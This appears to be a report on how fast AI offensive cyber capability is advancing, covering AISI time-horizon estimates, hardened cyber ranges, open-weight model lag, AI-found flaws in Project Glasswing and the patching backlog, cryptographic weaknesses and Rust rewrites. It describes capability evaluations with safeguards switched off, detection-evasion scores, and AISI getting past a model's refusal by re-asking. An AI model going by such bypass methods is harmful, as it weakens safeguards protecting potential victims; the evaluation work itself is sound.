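AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes how the UK institute does this. In each task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a small, self-contained system. Human experts were timed completing over a third of the tasks, and for the rest AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long they would take. Each attempt is limited to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, the newest models succeed so often that their success rate never falls to 80%, so their horizon can't be measured. The limit makes models comparable, but the results understate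 what they can do for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

A typical result is that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resemble those in AISI's set.

### Two series of estimates

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it put the doubling time of the 80% horizon at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when companies began releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later landed far above the two trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

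A separate series began as one person's side project. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks, with tasks that take humans from half a second to 25 hours. The 50% horizon doubled about every 5 months and reached 6 minutes for the best models. In a later update, Peters listed the weaknesses: each model got one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI estimates, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions, which cover only a narrow range of real attacks.

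Peters writes in *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering* that the project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian not-for-profit. Its larger study involved ten professional security experts and 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the 50% horizon doubled every 9.8 months from 2019 and every 5.7 months from 2024. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had horizons of about three hours with a 2-million-token budget.

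| Estimate | Kind of task | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | Cyberattack | 50% | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyberattack | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyberattack | 80% | 4.7 months since late 2024 |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyberattack | 50% | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | Software engineering | 80% | 4.2 months since late 2024 |

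Estimates of recent growth agree fairly well, given that the groups used different tasks and experts, but the horizons themselves don't belong on one curve. The increase from Peters's 6 minutes to Lyptus's three hours would be about five doublings in less than a year, but the tasks, the human timings and the number of attempts all changed between the two measurements.

The computing budget matters at least as much as the release date. Raising GPT-5.3-Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens increased its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at Lyptus's rate. An attacker who can afford five times as many tokens might cross a threshold most of a year earlier than the trend line implies.

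### An extrapolation and what happened

AISI's six longest tasks take an expert eight hours or more, with a maximum of twelve. How long should it have taken to get there from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes? Eight hours is 480 minutes, which is 30 times as long, and

$$\log_2 30 \approx 4.9 \text{ doublings}$$

This takes 23 months if the doubling time is 4.7 months, and 39 months if it is 8. Counting from Anthropic's release of Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the faster trend gives August 2027 and the slower one gives the end of 2028.

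Mythos Preview followed in April 2026, and by May AISI had reported that it completed all six long tasks on every attempt within the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and completed the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit. About seven months had passed since Sonnet 4.5, and for that date the faster trend gives a horizon of 45 minutes and the slower one 29 minutes.

AISI never offered its trend as a forecast, and the comparison is a little unfair because it starts from Sonnet 4.5, which was not the best model of its time at cyber tasks. But if the best model's horizon was twice as long, at 32 minutes, the faster trend would still take 18 months to reach eight hours. The result also rests on only six tasks. A model that would succeed at only 60% of all tasks of this length has about a 5% chance of passing all six, so an eight-hour horizon at 80% reliability is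 likely but not proven. Neither the higher starting point nor the small sample comes close to explaining a miss of more than a year.

There was even some reason to expect progress to slow at this stage. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's software tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If cyber tasks are similar, some of the growth before 2026 was easier to achieve, and going from 30 minutes to 8 hours should have taken longer than the fitted trend implied.

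AISI needed harder tests to measure how far ahead the newest models are, because those models fail almost none of its existing tasks.

### Attacks on whole networks

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, but it doesn't use them to calculate time horizons because it had only two in spring 2026. In The Last Ones, the model starts with a foothold in a company network of about 20 machines and has to get through 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Neither range had anyone defending it.

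In its paper on the cyber ranges The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, AISI reported that GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones with 10 million tokens, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8 with the same budget. The best single run up to then reached step 22. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

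AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and the NCSC helped to review the design. Unlike the older ranges, it has no weak path that the designers put there for models to find. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it is meant to test whether models can find a way through such a network by themselves. A model succeeds if it gains administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research network.

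AISI announced the results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table adds details from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
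| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. All twelve attempts succeeded, so the true success rate is very probably above 73%. AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer. The NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

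The jump from no successes to nothing but successes may overstate the gain in skill because the scoring is all-or-nothing, as in the earlier example of a five-step attack. Over 30 steps without second chances, going from 90% to 99% reliability per step raises the share of finished runs from 4% to 74%. But AISI also saw new behavior in its ranges. The Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

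The results have several limits, most of which make a real attack look easier than it would be:

- OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were off.
- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- Some Windows protections were off because they worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
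- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that faced the outside.
- The network was small, had no real users and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

In the other direction, Zorz notes that a better harness, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these limits. A security team would have had 15 hours to notice the median GPT-6.2 Astra run, and the new models have improved little at avoiding detection. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for Sol. A time horizon for exploitation tasks is therefore a poor guide to evasion. Irregular also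 saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This is consistent with AISI's result, because Zero Energy followed many recommended practices but had some protections switched off.

### How far open-weight models lag

OpenAI can restrict who uses the Astra models and monitor their use. Nobody can do this with open-weight models, so when attackers in general gain a capability depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed models in mid-2026.

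| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.5 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |

AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged the best closed models by 6 to 10 months. Lyptus estimated a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. That is also Lyptus's recent doubling time for the length of tasks models can handle, so open-weight models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

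The open-weight models are cheaper too. A 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got around this by asking again.

If the lag stays between 4 and 7 months, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns that it can't tell from its measurements whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A large jump could lengthen the lag for a while, or shorten it if other developers quickly work out how it was done.

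This lag is the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. The median fix time of 43 days given earlier would fit within four months, but only if someone has already found the flaw and written the patch.

Attackers have started to use the open models in earnest. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since late September, so the surge that had not appeared by then may now be beginning. The agency attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to ready-made attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. The rise therefore reflects cheaper and faster attacks of a familiar kind, and a longer time horizon may have contributed little to it.

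### No matching curve for defence

Nobody seems to have published a comparable series for patching, detection or response. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a paper on testing and containing such agents, states that there is no common measure of how quickly attackers and defenders work. It discusses a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company reported that a language model had cut the time needed to reconstruct the attack from days to hours. This apparently large gain for defence is uncertain because no human team did the same reconstruction for comparison.

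Attack tests alone also capture only part of a model's effect. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that public models had made complex attack tasks accessible to people who could not do them with the chatbots of 2025. RAND adds that tests of this kind leave out whatever help AI gives defenders.

Without a defensive curve, even a perfect offensive one can't show which side crosses its threshold first. Suppose the thresholds are eight-hour horizons for exploitation and repair, and both horizons start at 16 minutes. If the exploitation horizon doubles every 4.7 months, offence crosses after 23 months. With that same offensive curve, defence crosses first, after 20 months, if the repair horizon doubles every 4 months, but second, after 29 months, if it doubles every 6 months.

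Equal horizons also wouldn't mean that the two sides were evenly matched, since an eight-hour repair may be worth more or less than an eight-hour attack. And Mythos Preview beat the offensive date in this example by over a year.

### What a defensive curve could measure

Repair is the easiest defensive skill to start with, because the method used to measure attack skill would work almost unchanged. Researchers could take the tasks and scoring from CWE-bench, time security engineers on the tasks, and run both older and newer models. Heldt and colleagues made a small start by comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-5.5, but a trend needs many more models.

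Detection needs a unit other than the time an expert would take to spot an intruder, because it matters more whether the alarm comes before the intruder does damage. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which proposes a system of defensive AI agents, gives the average "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access and reaching a second machine, as 29 minutes, and the fastest on record as 27 seconds. A test could replay recorded intrusions amid ordinary network activity and measure the share that a model catches before breakout, at a fixed rate of false alarms. Plotting that share against models' release dates would produce a detection curve.

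For response, the quantity to follow is total time. *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model* (2026) divides an incident into the time to detect the attack, the time to form a response and the time to recover, so that

$$T_{\text{total}} = T_{\text{detect}} + T_{\text{respond}} + T_{\text{recover}}$$

A curve for the model's speed alone would be misleading here. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) describes a system that analyses a batch of log entries in under a minute, but notes that human decisions and approvals usually take up most of the response time. Suppose analysis takes 20 minutes, the decision and its approval two hours, and the clean-up 40 minutes. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, that step becomes 20 times faster, but the total falls by only 11%, from 180 minutes to 161. The average intruder would still reach a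 second machine long before the response was complete. BlueSTAR's designers also want to automate the decision, the step Chismon considers hardest to make safe.

Patch installation is too slow to test live with every new model, but researchers could simulate it. *VulnGym* (2026) simulates defenders who repeatedly scan a network, rank the flaws they find by priority and patch them one at a time. The time each patch takes depends on the organisation's effort, the kind of flaw and the number of affected machines. The simulation is meant for comparing patching policies, but researchers could also use it to estimate the effect of AI doubling the number of flaws found in each scan or halving the time each patch takes. They could then check the results against installation records from real companies.

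The most direct measure would pit attackers and defenders from different dates against each other in the same cyber range. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the attacker wins.

| | No defender | January's defending model | July's defending model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January's attacking model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| July's attacking model | 95% | 70% | 45% |

Today's ranges measure only the column without a defender, where the attacker's success rises from 60% to 95%. When both sides use the newest model of their time, the attacker's success rises from 30% in January to 45% in July, so offence has gained, but by less than the ranges measure. If July's defender held July's attacker to 20% instead of 45%, defence would have gained, but the column without a defender would be the same. AISI says it is adding active defences to its ranges, which would be a first step towards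 filling in the rest of such a table.

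## What happens when AI finds flaws in real software

Most tests of AI defenders end with a repaired copy of a program. Records from real projects also show how maintainers handled the flaw and sometimes whether users installed the patch. By November 2026, maintainers in the largest public record so far had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a two-year contest for AI systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists' systems found 54 of them (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of all the planted flaws or 80% of those found. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37%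 and patched 25%. (DARPA first put the number of planted flaws in the final at 70, which is where the 77% in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from.)

In these shares, a flaw counts as found if any team found it, so a maintainer who runs a single system should expect a lower share.

The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The teams supplied 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java programs, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. They supplied none for the six real flaws in C programs, although maintainers had found and patched one of the six themselves.

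In DARPA's figure of about $152 per task, a task is any one successful result, such as a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, or an assessment of a bug report. The figure is therefore not the price of a repaired flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that was patched. The $8,300 includes spending by all seven teams, which searched the same code, so one team working alone would spend less per flaw but would miss some.

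After the final, DARPA offered the finalists bonuses for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also searched more than a thousand open-source projects. The table shows the status of those findings as of 2 November, according to Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

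| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71% of those reported |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 | 12% of those reported |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown | |

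The security firms had checked 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. The 1,862 are less than a third of the flaws that the firms had confirmed. Some of the rest were already known or were bugs that maintainers were unlikely to fix. Anthropic also lacks the capacity to report every flaw it has confirmed, so much of the delay comes before maintainers hear about a flaw.

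The share of reported flaws with known patches has grown slowly. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes figures showing that by 22 May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97 of them, or 6%. That share had doubled by November, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

If all 629 patches made by November had gone to flaws reported by May, 39% of those flaws would have been fixed after more than five months. The share could be somewhat higher if Anthropic later dropped some of the May reports as duplicates or didn't notice some of the maintainers' fixes. In the simple model given earlier, better searching on both sides helps defenders only if they fix more than half of the flaws they find. The open-source part of Glasswing seems to be below that, even if users install every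 patch.

Maintainers initially patched a slightly larger share of the serious flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists 530 reported flaws of high or critical severity, of which maintainers had patched 75 (14%). Anthropic attributed the low number partly to most reports being recent and partly to overloaded maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

The same update gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, which is hard to reconcile with only 75 out of 530 being patched unless the average covers only flaws that already had a patch. Such an average is too low because it leaves out the slower cases, which are still unpatched. Suppose maintainers received 100 reports 30 days ago and have patched 14 of them, in 14 days on average. The other 86 have already waited 30 days, so the average for all 100 will be at least about 28 days, and that minimum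 rises until the last patch is out.

### How many findings are real and serious

The security company VulnCheck has followed Glasswing from the start and is much more critical of it. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed flaws, only 15 more than in September. That count comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. The dashboard's count rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months. Anthropic's two public counts of fixed flaws disagree, which may be partly because the ledger lists a flaw's project only after the disclosure period ends. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with the dashboard and found some of it justified and some based on a misreading.

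VulnCheck seems to have misread the ledger's duplicates. When they jumped from 2 to more than 1,600, it took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump reveals little about how often others find the same flaws. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger, which suggests that the 37,966 candidates include many repeats.

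An earlier VulnCheck post, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), gives better evidence of overlap with other finders. It identified 18 flaws that had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. By May, Anthropic and the outside firms had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and confirmed that rating for 62%. A headline count of serious flaws based on the model's own ratings should probably shrink by 40% or more.

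The 94% confirmation rate also depends on who confirms the bugs. The security firms count a bug as real even if it was already known or the maintainer won't fix it. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic has run since October that sends unreviewed reports to projects that opt in. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had published 34 of these reports by early November. They decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine. So about a quarter of the assessed reports were valid by the maintainers' standard. One project is a small sample, and people have searched curl's code unusually thoroughly, but each rejected report still takes up a maintainer's time.

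### Companies that fix their own code

Flaws get fixed much faster when whoever finds them owns the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of Claude Security, a tool for scanning and repairing a company's own code, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks using the weaker Opus 4.7. Anthropic says these fixes are faster because a company can repair its own code directly, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

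Anthropic's partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws after a month, but we don't know how many they fixed. Cornelißen notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products without announcing it. The share fixed across the whole project may therefore be well above the visible 12%. The successes that companies publish give too favorable a picture, because companies have little reason to announce a search that found nothing or a backlog they can't clear. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also fixed that many issues in its own systems, but we can't calculate a fix rate without knowing how many it found.

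The security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calling it a big problem that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it. The ledger partly addresses this. For each finding that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint, so outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered the details. Outsiders can't tell from the fingerprints what Anthropic left out of the ledger. In November the ledger had 7,349 entries, under a fifth of the number of candidates.

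OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, tries to send maintainers fixes along with reports of flaws. In its open-source branch, Patch the Planet, security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). OpenAI says more than 30 projects, including curl, Go and Python, have committed to take part. OpenAI's partner is Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in the AI Cyber Challenge. In the first week, the partners found hundreds of bugs and submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 problem reports to 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

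A proposed change becomes a patch only when the maintainers accept and release it, so these numbers aren't comparable with Anthropic's 629. According to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Focus on Software Remediation*, OpenAI's Codex Security tool has scanned more than 30 million changes in over 30,000 code collections. That figure measures scanning volume, which is even further from a fix rate.

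Both companies now describe fixing flaws as the bottleneck. When Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations to Glasswing in June, it promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and deploying the patches (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

### Patch volumes and installation

Software makers are releasing more patches. By May, a release from the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing for some time. VulnCheck counted 93,450 new entries in the CVE list, the main public catalogue of known flaws, between January and early November 2026, or about 300 a day.

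Very little of this can be traced to Glasswing. VulnCheck could attribute 442 entries, or 0.5%, to Anthropic. The true share found by AI is unknown, because other entries describe AI-found flaws without mentioning AI, and many of the flaws Anthropic has reported are not public yet.

Installing patches takes more work when they arrive in more separate releases, or when each release changes so much that a company has to test it for longer first. Five times as many patches therefore does not mean five times as much work. A Firefox user, for example, gets all 271 fixes in one update. A hospital that runs hundreds of programs from different vendors will notice the increase in patches much more than someone with one browser.

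More patches also give attackers more to study. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. In 2025, a full fix took a median of 43 days. At that pace, many machines will still be exposed when the details appear. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic plans to cut its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, starting in January 2027. This pushes maintainers to release patches sooner, but it could leave users with less time to install them.

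### Would attackers have used these flaws?

A fix makes people safer only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it. Of the 442 catalogue entries that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic, attackers are known to have exploited two.

VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that the programme worked, because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them. Or attackers may have exploited more of the flaws without anyone noticing, since the count includes only attacks that somebody detected and traced to a particular flaw. A count of 2 fits all three explanations, and we can't choose between them without knowing which flaws attackers had found for themselves.

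If attackers had a 10% chance of finding each of the 629 patched flaws on their own, the patches would have deprived them of about 63 usable flaws. At a 1% chance, the number would be about 6. The chance has probably risen since attackers gained access to better models, which makes the same patch more valuable now than it would have been in 2025.

Most attackers may not yet need new flaws. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC saw in autumn 2026 involved easier use of old weaknesses, not new ones. For a company that leaves known flaws open for months, installing existing patches may currently matter more than the discovery of many more flaws.

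### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, defenders apparently knew about a weakness before attackers did and already had a replacement. A smaller precedent came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presented two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

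On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. Each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government before announcing anything.

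The companies have not named the algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had been briefed and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA and elliptic curves are the two main families of older public-key methods.

Because the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, users have to switch to a different method rather than correct a few lines of code. The US standards institute NIST has already published post-quantum standards that rest on different mathematics, and the newly found weaknesses do not affect them. Defenders therefore skipped the two stages that delay most of Glasswing's findings and only had to install the new methods.

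Installing post-quantum cryptography is also slow. Eight large companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027. But US government auditors had found in October that federal agencies were behind with theirs (Geller, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*, 2026).

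Cloudflare has offered post-quantum encryption by default since 2022, and by spring 2026 over 65% of the human traffic it handles used it, according to heise online's *Cloudflare aims for full quantum security by 2029*. It will move the methods that prove a website or server is genuine to post-quantum versions in stages until 2029. Cloudflare chose those dates with quantum computers in mind, so 2029 may be too late if ordinary computers are enough to exploit the new weaknesses.

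It is hard to judge how long the defenders' head start will last, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that a third could do so soon. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, counting from December 2026, models comparable to those that found the weaknesses could be freely available between April and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish at about that time, and Cloudflare much later. However, the lag estimate comes from tests of hacking skill, and the lag could be quite different for cryptography.

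The companies may not have been the first to find these weaknesses. The weaknesses have always existed, and an intelligence agency that found one years ago would have kept it secret. Someone who records encrypted messages and decrypts them elsewhere leaves no trace on the victim's machines, so the absence of known attacks is only weak evidence that nobody found the weaknesses earlier.

New encryption also protects only the messages sent after it is installed. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt when they can. A company might switch in June 2027, after someone copied its messages in May. If those messages must stay secret for ten years, they are safe only if nobody learns to break the old method before 2037.

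## Rewriting and proving software to remove whole classes of flaw

Post-quantum cryptography replaces a whole method, so it also protects against undiscovered weaknesses in the old one. Developers can do something similar with ordinary software by rewriting a program in a language that rules out a certain kind of mistake. This removes the flaws of that kind, including those nobody knew about.

In the worked model given earlier, patching helps only as far as defenders find flaws and fix them. A rewrite lowers $N$, the number of flaws there are to find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 70 of them memory errors, and a perfect attacker finds them all. If defenders find half of the flaws and fix half of those, the attacker can use 75. If they instead remove all the memory errors and do nothing else, the attacker can use 30, and no improvement in the attacker's AI will raise that number. (An attacker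 who needs only one flaw still has 30 to choose from.)

The 70 in this example is realistic. In *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, Wallach (2026) attributes roughly 70% of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome to memory errors in C and C++ code.

### Memory errors and Rust's rules

In C and C++, programmers have to keep track of memory themselves. Suppose a music player stores the title of the current song in memory. When the user deletes the song, the program releases that memory, but the code that draws the screen still has its address. If the program then stores a friend's phone number there, the screen shows the number instead of the title. This error is only embarrassing, but in other programs the same kind can reveal secrets or give an attacker control.

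Rust is a memory-safe language, meaning that it rules out most errors of this sort. It does so through ownership rules, which the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) checks in advance:

- Every value has one owner, and Rust releases the value's memory when the owner goes away.
- Other code can borrow the value, but not for longer than the value exists.
- While one piece of code can change a value, no other code can use it.

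In the music player, the song list would own the title and the screen code would borrow it. The compiler would not build a program that could delete the title while the screen code was still using it. The other common memory error is reading or writing past the end of a list. Rust usually catches this while the program runs, by checking each position against the list's length and stopping the program if the position is out of range.

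Some code can't follow these rules, such as code that controls hardware or calls a library written in C. Programmers put it in blocks marked "unsafe", where they can do things the compiler can't check.

### What changed in Android

In the latest published figures for Android, from November 2025, *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory errors fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, compared with an industry norm of 70%. Google concentrated on writing new code in Rust, and much of the old C and C++ code remains.

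A falling share could also mean that other kinds of flaw became more common, so the number of memory-safety flaws per line is better evidence. Google found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even the upper end of the 95% range, about 1.1 per million, is some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

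About 4% of Android's Rust code, or 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe Rust is less error-prone than C because most of the language's checks still apply inside the blocks and reviewers read them more carefully.

The comparison probably overstates Rust's advantage, since people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers have now used AI tools to find memory errors in Rust's own core and standard libraries. In some cases, code without any unsafe blocks could trigger the errors. Rust's guarantee therefore depends on the unsafe code inside those libraries being correct, though that is much less code to check than every program that uses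 it.

Android still has many flaws. Its November 2026 update fixed 216, including a critical one that attackers could use without any action by the phone's owner (Abdullahi, 2026, *Google Fixes 216 Android Vulnerabilities*). Without a breakdown by type, we can't tell whether AI-assisted searches for flaws have changed the share of memory errors since 2025.

Google's developers had to undo medium and large changes in Rust about a quarter as often as those in C++, and Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Rust's added safety therefore did not slow them down.

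### Translating old code with AI

Writing new code in Rust leaves the old code as it was. Wallach cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 per line, which few owners of old software could pay. AI translation could be far cheaper. It usually involves four steps:

1. **Translate.** A tool splits the program into functions and data structures. A language model translates them, starting with the ones that the rest of the program depends on.
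2. **Compile.** The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks its rules, and the model tries again, often with the error messages to help.
3. **Test for equal behaviour.** The old and new versions receive the same inputs, and any difference in their outputs needs an explanation.
4. **Reduce unsafe code.** Developers or models replace unsafe blocks with ordinary Rust where they can.

Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company applied this approach to giflib, a C library that reads images. The third step used differential fuzzing, which runs both versions on large numbers of generated inputs. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version was as fast as the old one, but that the translation needed continuing human oversight.

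Wallach thinks it is harder to show that a translated program behaves the same as the original than to translate it, because old programs often lack good tests. It also isn't always clear what should count as the same behaviour. Wallach gives the example of a C program that greets the user by name and can crash if the user gives no name. A perfectly faithful translation would crash too, while a sensible one would give a greeting without a name.

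### TRACTOR and the translation benchmarks

DARPA started its TRACTOR programme in June 2025 to fully automate the translation of C into Rust. The goal is Rust as good as a skilled developer would write, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. Six teams are taking part, and a group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory does the testing. Wallach, who manages the programme, reported in 2026 that the first evaluation had used small, purpose-written C programs and that it was too early to call any team a winner.

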